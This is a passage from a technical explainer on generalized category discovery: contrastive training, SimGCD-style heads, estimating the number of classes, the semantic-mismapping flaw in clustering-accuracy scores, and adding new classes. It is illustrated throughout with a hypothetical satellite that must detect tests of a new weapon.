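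Suppose each embedding has five features and the rule compares which two are largest. Two weapon tests with embeddings (9, 1, 7, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 5, 1, 1) both have the first and third features on top, so the method marks them as the same class, even though one recording is much fainter. A detection with embedding (1, 8, 0, 7, 2) has the second and fourth on top, so the method marks it as different from both. These guesses then serve as training labels for a new part of the network, which learns to give the same answer for both inputs in a matching pair.

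The journal version, *AutoNovel* (2021), reports that this rule worked better than measuring the angle between embeddings, finding nearest neighbours or running k-means on small batches. It suggests that the rule did better because it ignores small values, which are mostly noise, and because it doesn't rely on distances between lists of numbers, which tend to become nearly equal as the lists get longer.

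A follow-up, *Novel Visual Category Discovery with Dual Ranking Statistics and Mutual Knowledge Distillation* (2021), compares parts of images as well as whole images. Comparing parts is stricter, so it gives more reliable "same class" predictions, while comparing whole images gives more reliable "different class" predictions. The network has a branch for each comparison, and the two branches learn from each other. This worked notably better than a single branch that took each kind of prediction from its more reliable source.

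AutoNovel and deep transfer clustering assume that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class. When Vaze and colleagues adapted AutoNovel to a mixture of known and new classes, the network fitted the known classes too closely. It correctly placed 62% of photographs of known car types but only 12% of those of new types.

### Contrastive training and guided k-means

Vaze and colleagues blamed the head, the part of the network that assigns inputs to classes. A head has to learn new classes from guessed labels, many of them wrong, while it learns known classes from correct ones. Their method for generalized category discovery has no head, and instead improves the embedding and then runs a form of k-means on it.

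They start from DINO and continue training its last block with two contrastive losses, which pull some pairs of embeddings together and push others apart. The first applies to all images and needs no labels. For each image i, the system makes an altered copy, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and calculates

loss = −log [exp(zᵢ · zᵢ′ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₙ / τ)]

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the embeddings of the image and its copy, the dot product measures their similarity, and τ controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate. The sum runs over everything else in the batch. If the similarities after division by τ are 3 for the copy and 1 and 0 for two other images, the loss is −log(20.1/23.8), or 0.17. If the image with a similarity of 1 had a similarity of 3 instead, the loss would rise to 0.72, and training would push that image away.

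The second loss has the same form but applies only to labelled images. It replaces the altered copy with the other images that have the same label, and averages over them. The total loss is 0.65 times the first loss plus 0.35 times the second.

The first loss also pushes apart two photographs of the same new class, because the network has no label to show that they belong together. The second pulls different members of a class together, but only for known classes. Neither works well alone, as the results on CIFAR-100, which has 80 known and 20 new classes, make clear. These are clustering accuracies in percent:

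| Version | All | Known | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older type of network (ResNet-50), plain k-means | 34.0 | 34.8 | 32.4 |
| Vision transformer, plain k-means | 52.0 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| With the first loss only | 54.6 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| With the second loss only | 60.5 | 72.2 | 35.0 |
| With both losses | 71.1 | 78.3 | 56.6 |
| With both losses and guided k-means | 73.0 | 76.2 | 66.5 |

Changing the network mattered about as much as the contrastive training. Both networks were trained on ImageNet without labels, and their performance differs much less when they are used as ordinary classifiers, so the newer network's embeddings seem particularly suited to clustering. The second loss on its own made results on the new classes worse, which is direct evidence that relying on known classes can interfere with grouping new ones.

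The last row uses what Vaze and colleagues call semi-supervised k-means. The centre for each known class starts at the average of its labelled examples, which always stay in that class's group. For the new classes, a standard procedure picks unlabelled inputs at random as starting centres, favouring distant ones. Unlabelled inputs can join any group.

Here is a small example. A known class has one labelled detection at (0, 0), and there are six unlabelled ones at (1, 0), (0, 1), (8, 8), (9, 8), (8, 9) and (20, 0). Suppose the system looks for two groups, the known class and one new class, and the new centre starts at (8, 8):

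1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) join the known class. The three points around (8, 8) join the new class. So does (20, 0), which lies 14.4 from the new centre and 20 from the known one.
2. The known centre moves to (0.33, 0.33) and the new one to (11.25, 6.25), well away from the three points it is meant to represent.
3. No point now changes group, so the algorithm stops.

With three groups, (20, 0) becomes a class with one member, and the other new centre is at (8.33, 8.33). The lone point might be a sensor fault or the first test of a second weapon. K-means gives it its own group in both cases, so a system needs a separate rule, such as a minimum group size, to keep isolated inputs in the buffer.

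The result also depends on the starting point. If the search for two groups starts its new centre at (20, 0), the three points around (8, 8) are closer to the known centre and join the known class. The known centre then moves towards them and the algorithm stops, leaving the likely new weapon in the known class. With the usual random choice of starting points, this would happen about half the time. Running k-means repeatedly and keeping the result with the smallest total squared distance avoids this here, since the total is 157 for the first solution and 195 for the second.

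In the 2022 experiments, the method placed 49% of images from new bird species correctly, against 28% for the better of two adapted methods with classification heads. For new types of car, the figures were 30% and 19%. The adapted methods sometimes did better on known classes, but did worse on new ones as a result. The collection closest to a practical use was Herbarium19, which contains photographs of dried plants. Botanists believe that about 80,000 plant species remain undiscovered, and describing a new species takes about 35 years from when a specimen is collected. On Herbarium19, the method correctly placed 27% of new-species images and 35% of all unlabelled images.

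### Trainable heads return

SimGCD, published in 2023, showed that a head can work after all, and many later methods build on it. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Retrieval*, give a clear account of its mechanism. It keeps the two contrastive losses and adds one trainable vector, called a prototype, for each known and each new class. An input's probability for a class depends on the angle between its embedding and that class's prototype:

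p(class k) = exp(cos(h, t_k) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(h, t_j) / τ)

Here h is the embedding, t_k is the prototype of class k, and the sum runs over all prototypes. With τ at 0.1 and two prototypes, cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

Labelled inputs train the prototypes in the usual way. For the rest, the system makes two altered copies of each input and trains the network to predict for one copy what it predicted for the other. A network could meet this demand by putting every unlabelled input in the same class. SimGCD prevents that with an entropy term:

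classification loss = (1 − λ) × (disagreement between copies) + λ × (error on labelled inputs) − ε × H

H is the entropy of the average prediction, −Σ p̄_k log p̄_k, where p̄_k is the average probability of class k over a batch. With five classes, H is 0 if all inputs go to one class and 1.61 if they spread evenly. Because the formula subtracts H, training pushes the predictions towards an even spread.

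The entropy term's preference for equal classes suits benchmarks whose classes are similar in size, but it could cause errors on the satellite's data. Suppose that of 1,000 daily detections, 998 are divided evenly among the four known classes and 2 are of the new weapon. A correct classification has an H of about 1.40. The entropy term would reward the network for moving known-class detections into the new class until that class held 20% of all detections. A small ε limits this effect, and grouping only rejected inputs would increase the weapon's share, but the term would still favor equal classes.

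Later methods try to improve on SimGCD. SPTNet learns small adjustments to regions of the input image. DebGCD trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class to help it judge whether an unlabelled input belongs to any of them. Xu and colleagues' method, RPC, adds the assumption that members of a new class should all resemble the known classes in the same way. For example, one weapon might consistently have a similarity of 0.7 to known missiles, 0.6 to space launches and 0.1 to aircraft. RPC trains inputs with similar embeddings to have similar profiles of these values. When Xu and colleagues left out this part, accuracy on new bird species fell from 64.8% to 61.5%. Profiles can't separate two weapons that have the same similarities to the known classes.

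The comparison by Xu and colleagues shows how clustering accuracy has changed, in percent:

| Method | Birds, known | Birds, new | Cars, known | Cars, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | 38.9 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| AutoNovel, adapted | 51.6 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 12.1 |
| Vaze and colleagues | 56.6 | 48.7 | 57.6 | 29.9 |
| SimGCD | 65.6 | 57.7 | 71.9 | 45.0 |
| SPTNet | 68.8 | 65.1 | 79.2 | 49.3 |
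| DebGCD | 71.8 | 63.5 | 81.6 | 57.4 |
| RPC | 73.2 | 64.8 | 81.0 | 57.8 |

Methods have improved greatly on new classes since 2022, but the latest gains are small. RPC scores slightly below SPTNet on new bird classes and less than half a point above DebGCD on new car classes. These methods also receive the correct number of classes in advance, which no warning system would have.

### When known classes help and when they mislead

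AutoNovel assumes that new classes have "some degree of visual similarity" to known ones, so that an embedding learned from the known classes suits both. A more precise condition is that the differences between known classes should be of the same kind as those that distinguish new classes.

Suppose the known classes differ only in burn time, and none of them turns in flight. A network trained on them might give burn time a weight of 1 and turning a weight of 0.05. A known missile with a burn time of 5 and no turning would then be 0.5 units in the embedding from a weapon with the same burn time and a turning score of 10. If burn times of known missiles vary by 1 unit, the weapon falls among them. If the known classes had also included two aircraft types that differ mainly in how they turn, training would have given turning a larger weight. Dietterich and Guyer found that additional labelled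 classes improve rejection, which suggests that such classes might also help with grouping.

Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, studied how labelled and unlabelled inputs interfere with each other during training. Labelled inputs update the network in fairly consistent directions, while unlabelled ones update it in many directions because their guessed labels are unreliable. The labelled inputs therefore dominate and pull the embeddings of new classes towards those of known ones. The noisy updates from unlabelled inputs also weaken the separation between known classes.

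Zheng and colleagues measure the first effect by finding the main directions in which known-class embeddings vary and calculating the share of the new-class embeddings' squared length that lies along them. If the only main direction is the first axis, an embedding of (3, 4) has a share of 9/25, or 36%. In SimGCD, this share rose sharply early in training and then stayed high. Their remedy weakens each unlabelled input's push along the known-class directions, but does so less if the input already looks like a known class, because many unlabelled inputs do belong to one. This improved several existing methods, with and without heads.

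The measure explains failures afterward but can't predict them for a new weapon, because calculating it requires knowing which inputs belong to new classes. An operator has no equivalent test to run beforehand.

Medical images show how much the bias can matter. In Kvasir, a collection of pictures from inside the digestive tract, known and new conditions can differ only in small details of the tissue. MedXplore filters out repetitive background patterns and highlights regions that differ from their surroundings. It also adjusts the margins between classes according to how difficult each image is. With these changes, its rate of misclassifying new conditions as known ones fell from 14.5% to 0.8%. Like SimGCD, it needs the number of classes in advance.

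Safaei and Patel's method for video addresses the same bias by dividing part of the network. It adds eight small modules, four intended for known classes and four for new ones, and trains the system to use both sets. Another loss discourages switching modules abruptly between consecutive frames. Safaei and Patel report large gains over SPTNet on three human-action datasets, particularly for new classes. A launch recording is also a sequence, so this work may be more relevant to the satellite than methods for single photographs.

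### Assigning inputs one at a time

Guided k-means works on a whole collection. It can assign a later detection to the nearest existing centre, but it has to be rerun to form another class. SimGCD's head can also label a single detection, but only with a class it had a prototype for during training. MINAS is a compromise that labels most inputs immediately and delays only the unfamiliar ones.

On-the-fly discovery, which Zheng and colleagues list as a separate line of research, must assign each input to a group as it arrives. One way to do this is to keep only the sign of each number in the input's embedding. An input with the embedding (2, −1, 3) gets the code "+ − +", and all inputs with that code form a group. A new code starts a new group, so the system needs neither a buffer nor a preset number of classes.

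However, small differences can split a class. If the second number is −0.1 in one recording of a weapon and 0.1 in the next, the two recordings get different codes. A warning system could use a quick method like this for the person on duty and group the stored recordings more carefully later.

### Estimating the number of classes

K-means requires the number of groups as an input. Choosing the number that gives the smallest total squared distance doesn't work, because adding groups can always reduce that total. In the small example it falls from 157 with two groups to 2.7 with three, and it would reach 0 if every point had its own group.

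Vaze and colleagues use the labelled data to choose the number of groups. They run k-means on all the data with different numbers of groups, ignoring the labels, and then check how well the groups match the known classes. Each group can match only one class, and vice versa. Suppose two known missile types have 50 labelled examples each. With too few groups, k-means may merge the types, and only 50 of the 100 examples count as correct. With too many, it may split one type into groups of 30 and 20, and 80 count as correct. The best number should lie in between. A search algorithm finds it without trying every value, which makes the method practical for hundreds of classes.

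| Collection | True number of classes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 109 |
| Birds | 200 | 231 |
| Cars | 196 | 230 |
| Plants | 683 | 520 |

The estimates are good for everyday objects but worse for classes that resemble each other. CIFAR-100 is also an easy case, since 80 of its 100 classes are known.

Vaze and colleagues add that the number of classes depends on how people choose to label the images. Someone could label the car photographs by manufacturer, model or variant, and get a different number each time. The labelled classes determine how finely the method divides the new ones. The method may put two new weapons into one group if the satellite's training data have a single class for all known missiles, or split images of one weapon into two groups if the data have a class for every version of every missile.

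The method also depends on labelled accuracy changing with the number of groups, and it may not change when a new class is small. In the satellite's data, k-means might separate the four known classes equally well with four groups, where the weapon tests join the known missiles, and with five, where the tests form their own group. Two weapon tests among 1,000 detections would hardly affect the score.

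Zhao, Wen and Han estimate the number of classes while the network is learning, because better embeddings should make the classes easier to count. Their method starts with one and a half times as many groups as there are known classes, and models each group as a cloud of points with two halves. It is likely to split a group whose halves are clearly separate and similar in size, and to merge two groups that overlap heavily. It never splits a group that contains labelled examples or merges two known classes. The network then trains with the updated groups, and the process repeats.

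This produced an estimate of 112 new bird species, compared with 131 from the earlier search and a true number of 100. Zhao and colleagues' accuracy on birds was only modestly lower with their own estimate (52.0%) than with the true number (55.4%).

But the estimate depends on the initial guess and on how many classes are known. For CIFAR-10, with five new classes in this test, initial guesses from 3 to 10 all produced the correct estimate, but a guess of 100 produced 14. When only 20 bird species were known and 180 were new, the method estimated 93 new species and the earlier search 87, about half the true number. The satellite has four known classes, so its operators should treat any such estimate with caution.

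### Rare classes and the fewest examples

How many examples a candidate class needs depends on the method. ECSMiner requires more examples than a set threshold, and Masud and colleagues found that thresholds from 20 to 100 worked best. Lower thresholds caused more false announcements of new classes, because unrelated outliers can look like a small group by chance. Higher thresholds made ECSMiner miss real classes with too few members in a chunk of data. In MINAS, the user sets the minimum.

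K-means has no fixed minimum group size, but it tends to merge small groups into larger ones. Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 ordinary detections, half of them at −3 on some measurement because of haze and half at 3, plus two weapon tests at 50. If k-means forms two groups, the solution with the smallest total squared distance, about 4,400, separates hazy detections from clear ones and puts the weapon tests with the clear ones. Giving the tests their own group would raise the total to 9,000, because all the ordinary detections would share the other group. Five tests at 50 would be enough to form a separate group, but if the tests lie at 23, 24 are needed. The minimum therefore depends on how distinctive the weapon is and how varied the other detections are. Allowing more groups lowers the minimum but also produces more meaningless groups.

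The benchmarks provide little evidence about very rare classes. New species make up two thirds of the unlabelled images in the bird collection, although each has only about 30. Class sizes vary much more in the plant collection, where accuracy on new classes was only 27%. The estimate of 520 plant species was also far too low, possibly because species with few images had merged with more common ones. Plants are difficult for other reasons too, so rarity may explain only part of this. In Komorniczak's streams, methods that look for changes in the data were worse at detecting new classes when these made up 10% of inputs than when they made up 30%. The smallest share tested was 5%, which is 25 times the satellite's.

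Grouping only the rejected inputs makes weapon tests a larger share of the data. At the looser threshold from the previous section, the satellite would collect 51 weapon tests in 27 days, along with about 1,350 ordinary detections. At the stricter threshold, collecting 51 weapon tests would take 51 days, but the buffer would contain only about 51 ordinary detections. The second buffer is far easier to group, but it leaves out half of the weapon tests, probably those that look most like known missiles, so the resulting group may misrepresent what the weapon usually looks like.

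## How to tell whether the discovered groups are right

A grouping method gives each input a group number. On a benchmark, researchers know the true classes and can compare the groups with them, although the usual way of checking has a serious flaw. The satellite's operators have no true labels for a new weapon, so they need other checks.

### Pairing groups with classes

Group numbers are arbitrary. Suppose four detections come from weapons A, A, B and B, and a method puts them in groups 2, 2, 1 and 1. The grouping is perfect, but a scorer who expected group 1 to mean weapon A would count four errors. Scorers therefore need to pair groups with true classes before counting errors, and they usually choose the one-to-one pairing that makes the most inputs correct.

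The best pairing isn't always obvious. Suppose two groups contain these detections:

| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 45 |
| Group 2 | 40 | 5 |

Pairing group 1 with weapon A, the most common weapon in that group, leaves weapon B for group 2, and 55 detections count as correct. Pairing group 1 with weapon B and group 2 with weapon A raises the count to 85.

Two groups allow only two pairings, but ten groups allow 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all:

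1. For each group, calculate how many matches it would lose by taking each class instead of its best one. Group 1 loses 0 with weapon A and 5 with weapon B. Group 2 loses 0 with A and 35 with B.
2. Both groups do best with weapon A, so subtract the smallest loss in each column, which is 0 for A and 5 for B. Group 1 now has losses of 0 and 0, and group 2 has 0 and 30. This can't change which pairing is best, because every pairing uses each column once.
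3. Look for a pairing that uses only zeros. Here it is group 1 with weapon B and group 2 with weapon A.

Larger tables may need further adjustments before such a pairing exists.

Clustering accuracy is the share of unlabelled inputs that are correct under this pairing, here 85/140, or 61%. Researchers usually report it separately for all inputs, for known classes and for new classes. Vaze and colleagues find one pairing for all the unlabelled inputs, then use it to calculate accuracy within the known classes and within the new ones.

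Earlier code for novel class discovery computed a separate pairing for each part, which lets the same group count twice. Suppose group 1 holds 80 known missiles and 60 weapon tests, while group 2 holds 20 missiles and 40 weapon tests. Separate pairings give an accuracy of 80% on missiles and 60% on weapon tests, both using group 1. A single pairing gives 80% and 40%. Vaze and colleagues consider separate pairings too optimistic, and Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the single pairing canonical in *ProtoGCD*. *PACO* (2026), which presents a method that groups inputs as they arrive, uses both but treats the single pairing as the main result.

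Even with a single pairing of groups to classes, the separate accuracy figures for known and new classes can mislead. In the previous section's CIFAR-100 results, guided k-means slightly lowered accuracy on known classes and raised it on new ones. Vaze and colleagues think the pairing assigned some clean groups to new classes because this raised total accuracy. With separate pairings, guided k-means improved accuracy on both known and new classes.

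### How the usual score hides errors

Pairing every group with a true class makes sense for k-means because all its group numbers are arbitrary. But methods with a trainable head, such as SimGCD, have one output for each known class, and labelled examples fix its meaning. When a detection goes to the "known missile" output, the system reports a known missile. Researchers still pair all the outputs afresh when they score these methods.

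Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, show what can go wrong. Their example has one known and one new class, which could be a known missile and a new weapon:

| | True known missile | True new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| "Known missile" output | 7 | 46 |
| "New class" output | 44 | 5 |

If the outputs keep their original meanings, 7 + 5 = 12 detections are correct. Swapping the meanings makes 46 + 44 = 90 count as correct, so the Hungarian algorithm swaps them. If these 102 detections were the whole test, the swap would raise accuracy from 12% to 88% by counting 90 errors as correct.

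Wang and colleagues call this semantic mismapping. It can also involve three or more outputs that exchange classes in a cycle. They prove that a cycle raises the score exactly when it gains more matches than it loses. The swap above raises the score because it gains 90 matches and loses 12.

This is about the worst error a warning system could make without lowering its score. The system labeled 46 tests of a new weapon as launches of a familiar missile. The output that should reveal the weapon contains mostly ordinary missiles, so an analyst who opened it would probably dismiss it. Yet the usual score counts those 46 tests as found, out of 51 weapon tests, or 90%.

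Others had noticed the problem earlier. Roy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Class-incremental Novel Class Discovery*, pointed out that a classifier can mistake every known class for a new one, and vice versa, and still score 100%. They proposed keeping the known labels fixed, but for a setting where the unlabelled training data contain only new classes. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, found that a classifier that never used its new-class outputs still scored above zero on new classes, but they continued to use the same score.

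### A corrected score

Wang and colleagues' corrected score, semantics-preserving evaluation, works as follows:

1. Each known-class output keeps its label. An input from a known class is correct only if it goes to the output for that class.
2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs only the new-class outputs with the new classes.
3. Any known-class input in a new-class output counts as an error, and so does any new-class input in a known-class output.

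The example then scores 12. For methods without a head, Wang and colleagues use the labelled examples to match each known class to a group, and keep these matches fixed during scoring.

They scored the same predictions both ways for seven combinations of method and pretrained network. These are accuracies on new classes, in percent:

| Collection | Best by the usual score | Usual score | Corrected score | Largest drop among the seven |
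|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProtoGCD | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0 |
| ImageNet-100 | GET | 92.0 | 92.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LegoGCD | 86.0 | 86.0 | 2.1 |
| Birds | GET | 75.0 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| Aircraft | GET-TAR | 58.3 | 57.1 | 3.0 |
| Cars | GET | 74.6 | 70.8 | 12.3 |
| Plants (Herbarium19) | GET | 41.1 | 17.1 | 25.6 |

(GET and GET-TAR build on the vision-language model CLIP. LegoGCD is a successor to SimGCD.)

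The correction changes nothing on CIFAR-10 and little on birds, but it overturns the ranking on plants. There, SimGCD with CLIP falls from second place to last as its score drops from 38.26% to 12.63%. GET drops from first to fourth, and ProtoGCD rises from sixth to first with a score of only 18.5%.

For SimGCD with CLIP, the usual pairing reassigned 119 of the 341 known-species outputs to new species. This added 3,076 correct answers among 25,356 images, raising overall accuracy by 12 percentage points. It also took those outputs away from known species, lowering the score on them from the corrected 77% to 64%. The usual score concealed that the method is good at recognizing known plants but very poor at detecting new ones.

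Wang and colleagues find the largest gaps where classes closely resemble each other. The number of classes probably matters too, since SimGCD with CLIP also lost 7 points on the full ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 varied classes.

Methods that group embeddings directly are less affected. Wang and colleagues tested one, SelEx, with an added refinement, and its accuracy on new plants fell only from 30.1% to 28.2%. This moved it from last place among the plant results under the usual score to first under the corrected one. The result covers only one clustering method on one collection, and GET still beats it easily on cars. Even so, the move from k-means to trainable heads may have brought less progress on difficult collections than researchers believed.

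The usual score can also hide improvements. Wang and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One pushes the total probability given to known classes towards their estimated share of the data, and the other keeps the new-class outputs distinct from each other. For SimGCD with CLIP, this raised accuracy on new plants from 12.6% to 43.6% but lowered it on known plants from 77% to 58%. By the usual score, the gain on new plants was less than 7 points.

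That result relied on knowing what fraction of the known-class images had labels. The method uses this fraction to calculate the known classes' share of the unlabelled data. When an algorithm estimated the labelled fraction instead, accuracy on new plants was 32.7%. The satellite's operators would have the same difficulty, because they don't know α.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Wang and colleagues yet, and the usual score remains in use. In *When Recognition Meets Discovery*, a November paper, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that their addition to DebGCD raises accuracy on new plants from 38.5% to 39.0%. This half-point gain is hard to interpret because the usual score overstated the results of all seven head-based combinations on this collection by at least 17 points. The previous section's comparison of methods also uses the usual score, so its figures for cars may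 be several points too high.

The usual score still suits methods whose outputs are all arbitrary, and it allows comparisons with older results. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. For a warning system, only the corrected score measures what the operators would be told.

### What benchmarks give the method in advance

Most tests give the method the number of classes to find. Wang and colleagues do this in their main results, and the classifier in *Attribute-Evidence Learning with Multimodal Prompt for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) has exactly one output for each known and new class.

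Wang and colleagues also tested SimGCD with estimated numbers of classes. For 100 new bird species, the estimates were 131 with DINO embeddings and 112 with CLIP. For 98 new types of car, they were 132 and 136. Corrected accuracy on new classes hardly changed in one case and rose by 2 to 6 points in the other three. Moderate overestimates therefore don't seem to hurt the score, perhaps because the spare outputs absorb odd images, but an analyst would have to examine 30 or so extra groups. Underestimates can lower the score, because a class without its own group gets no correct answers.

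Most tests also provide all the unlabelled inputs at once, whereas the satellite's detections arrive day by day. As He and colleagues note, most methods are scored on the same unlabelled collection they trained on, so the results don't show how well the methods would handle later inputs. Vaze and colleagues also assume that labelled and unlabelled images come from similar conditions, an assumption that a change of season or sensor would violate.

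### Checks without true labels

Once a classifier is in use, operators can't calculate either score for a new class, but they can at least check which groups the labelled inputs end up in. Wang and colleagues measured the share of labelled images that SelEx put in the right known-class group. On plants it was 83%, a sign that even the known classes were mixed up. But a high share is only weak evidence that the new groups are right. On cars, SelEx put 99.75% of labelled images in the right group, yet its corrected accuracy on new types was only 49%.

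Plots of the embeddings can also mislead. Wang and colleagues plotted GET's embeddings of ten new plant species, and several species formed clear clusters, even though GET's corrected accuracy on new plants was 17%. The embeddings can separate a species well even when the classification head assigns it to a known class.

**Stability under resampling.** Operators can draw a random 80% of the buffered detections, group them again and repeat this many times. If two detections nearly always share a group when both are drawn, their grouping doesn't depend on a few outliers or a particular starting point. In the k-means example from the previous section, repeated runs would show that the starting point decided whether three likely weapon tests formed their own group.

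A grouping can stay the same when the data are resampled and still follow the wrong property. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman built a test for this called Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The pictures vary independently in shape, texture, colour and number of objects, with ten possibilities for each, so there are four equally valid ways to sort them. Plain k-means on DINOv2 embeddings matched the shapes with 98% accuracy, but the colours and textures with only about 12%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Resampling the pictures would presumably produce the same shape groups each time, but those groups would not help someone who wanted to sort by colour.

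Repeating the grouping with a different network might expose such a preference, but not reliably. Of the ten pretrained networks in the test, nine favoured shape and one colour, so agreement between two of the nine would only show that they share a bias.

Labelled classes reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained SimGCD, starting from DINOv2, with half of the colours labelled, and it reached 87% on colour, while a much smaller network with no pretraining reached 97%.

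Resampling can also reject a real class that has few examples. In the previous section's example, a buffer held 1,000 ordinary detections and five distinctive weapon tests, just enough for k-means to give the tests their own group. A random 80% sample would leave out two or more of the five about a quarter of the time, and k-means would then merge the remaining tests with ordinary detections. For a very rare weapon, instability is therefore weak evidence against a group.

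**Agreement with a second sensor.** Suppose the satellite's software groups 51 detections together, and a radar tracked 20 of the same launches. The radar's software groups its tracks without using the infrared data. If 18 of the 20 fall in a radar group that contains only 5% of all tracks, the agreement is very unlikely to be chance, because we would expect only one to fall there by chance. Haze or a fault in the infrared sensor would not explain it either.

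The infrared and radar systems could still agree on the wrong groups if something other than weapon type affects both. For example, if the foreign state conducts all its tests at one range, both systems might have grouped launches by location. Operators can reduce this risk by removing location and time from the data before grouping. Some real classes are also likely to fail the check. Two weapons with the same engine but different warheads may look identical in infrared but move differently on radar, and the radar may not cover the test range.

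**Expert inspection.** Vaze and colleagues advise checking results by hand in sensitive uses. An analyst can check a random sample of each group instead of every recording. If 10 recordings sampled from a large group all show the same weapon, the analyst can be 95% confident that it makes up at least 74% of the group. With 30 recordings, this rises to 90%. The sample has to be random because the recordings nearest the centre of a group are usually the cleanest.

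Expert review is limited because nobody has seen the new weapon before, so the analyst can judge only whether the recordings resemble each other, not whether they match a reference. People can also find a pattern in almost any collection. One safeguard is to mix in groups of randomly chosen detections without telling the analyst which groups are random.

A vision-language model might help to name a group. *PANDAS* (2024), which presents a method for discovering new kinds of objects in images, explores this approach because labels for new classes may be impossible to obtain. For a secret weapon, the model could suggest only a general term such as "glider" or "rocket".

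Inspecting a new group also doesn't reveal the members it lacks. In Wang and colleagues' example, 46 of the 51 weapon tests were labelled "known missile", so an analyst who checked only new groups would never find them. Experts should therefore sample the known classes too. Five random recordings from the 53 labelled "known missile" in that example would almost certainly include a weapon test. Missed tests are far rarer in the satellite's data, so random checks there would take years to find one (see the section on thresholds).

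## Adding a confirmed class to the classifier

If the checks confirm that a group of 51 detections comes from one new weapon, the classifier still can't report that weapon, because its list of classes hasn't changed. Adding a fifth class completes one round of open-world recognition, Bendale and Boult's cycle of rejecting, collecting, labelling and learning. Each update can also reduce the system's accuracy on the old classes and its ability to reject the next new class.

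### The nearest non-outlier method

Bendale and Boult's own system, nearest non-outlier, makes the learning step very cheap. It represents each class by the average of its examples and scores an input like this (leaving out a constant):

fit with a class = 1 − (distance to the class mean) / τ

The system gives the input the label of the best-fitting class. If no fit is above zero, meaning that every class mean is at least τ away, it rejects the input. To add a class, the system averages the newly labelled examples and stores the result as its mean.

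For example, let τ be 4, with known missiles centred at (0, 0) and aircraft at (10, 0). The system rejects tests of a new weapon around (5, 5), which are about 7.1 from both centres. Once an analyst has labelled them, (5, 5) becomes a class mean, and a later test at (5, 6) has a fit of 0.75. But a second new weapon at (7, 7), which the system would have rejected before the update, is only 2.8 from the new mean, so the system labels it as the first weapon. Each added class covers a region of radius τ in which the system no longer rejects anything.

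Bendale and Boult tested the method on ImageNet photographs. They learned a distance metric from 50 or 200 initial classes, which took 15 to 22 hours, and chose τ at the same stage. They kept both fixed while adding classes. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, nearest non-outlier was about 74% more accurate, in relative terms, than a plain nearest-mean classifier. This comparison favors nearest non-outlier because the plain classifier can't reject anything, so it gets every unknown image wrong. But letting the plain classifier reject images using a threshold on softmax probability hardly helped.

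As the number of known classes grew, accuracy on known classes alone fell quickly, while accuracy with unknown classes included stayed fairly stable, so the two ended up close together. With many known classes, telling them apart was about as hard as handling unknown ones.

### Who names a group, and what a label costs

Labelling a sample from each group takes much less time than labelling every rejected input. At the looser threshold, the satellite collects about 1,400 flagged detections in 27 days. At two minutes each, an analyst would need about 47 hours to label them all, but less than seven hours to label ten from each of 20 groups.

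A few labels can greatly improve accuracy on new classes. In *Active Generalized Category Discovery*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started from SimGCD and added 500 labels over five rounds, or 2.5 per class for 200 kinds of bird and 5 per class for 100 kinds of aircraft. Accuracy on new classes rose by 25.5 points for birds and 23.5 for aircraft. The system selects examples to label evenly across the groups it predicts are new. It starts with examples it classifies with high confidence and moves to uncertain ones once the groups are stable. It also has to match each label to one of the classifier's arbitrary group numbers.

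In *OpenGCD*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared labelling every rejected image individually with correcting groups that an algorithm had already formed. After three rounds of adding classes on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 50.9% with individual labels and 50.4% with corrected groups. After two rounds on bird images, it was 47.7% with individual labels and 45.9% with corrected groups. Correcting groups therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, although a person still had to look through each new group for images that didn't belong.

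Language models can suggest names for new classes. In *GLEAN*, Zou, Singh and colleagues (2025) grouped short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, then gave a language model the ten texts nearest the centre of each group and asked for a name and a description. A full run, including other queries to the model, cost less than a dollar. The names covered 77% of the true classes when half the classes were already known, and 58% when a tenth were. Coverage fell from 58% to 23% when the model was given ten random texts per group instead. Central examples are therefore better for naming a group, although checking it is better done with random ones.

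In one of Zou and colleagues' failures, a group contained two questions about topping up an account by card and three about which cards the bank supports, and the model named the whole group "top_up_by_card". The prompt called for a single name without explanation, so the output could not show that the group was mixed. They mainly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably produce better names. But an analyst should still check that the examples belong together before naming the group.

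Jafarzadeh and colleagues' system forms its own groups and can learn a group as a new class even if it has no name. On ImageNet, systems that checked each group's quality before learning it did significantly better than simple combinations of standard components. For launch warning, someone still has to decide what alarm the new class should trigger.

### Why learning a new class erodes the old ones

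Class-incremental learning is the study of how to add classes to a classifier in stages. Its main problem is forgetting. If a network trains only on examples of the new class, each training step raises the new class's score on those examples and lowers the scores of all the other classes, and there are no old examples to counteract this.

Suppose an embedding measures three features: steady burn, sharp cut-off and gliding. A known missile has the embedding (3, 1, 0), and the missile class has the weights (1, 1, 0), so the missile's logit for its own class is 4. The new weapon has the embedding (3, 0, 3), and its class starts with weights of zero. Training on weapon tests alone could move the weapon class's weights to (0.9, 0, 0.9) and the missile class's to (0.1, 1, −0.9). The known missile then gets a logit of 1.3 for its own class and 2.7 for the weapon class, so the classifier mislabels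 it. The error occurs because both have a steady burn, and training raised the weapon class's weight on that feature while lowering the missile class's.

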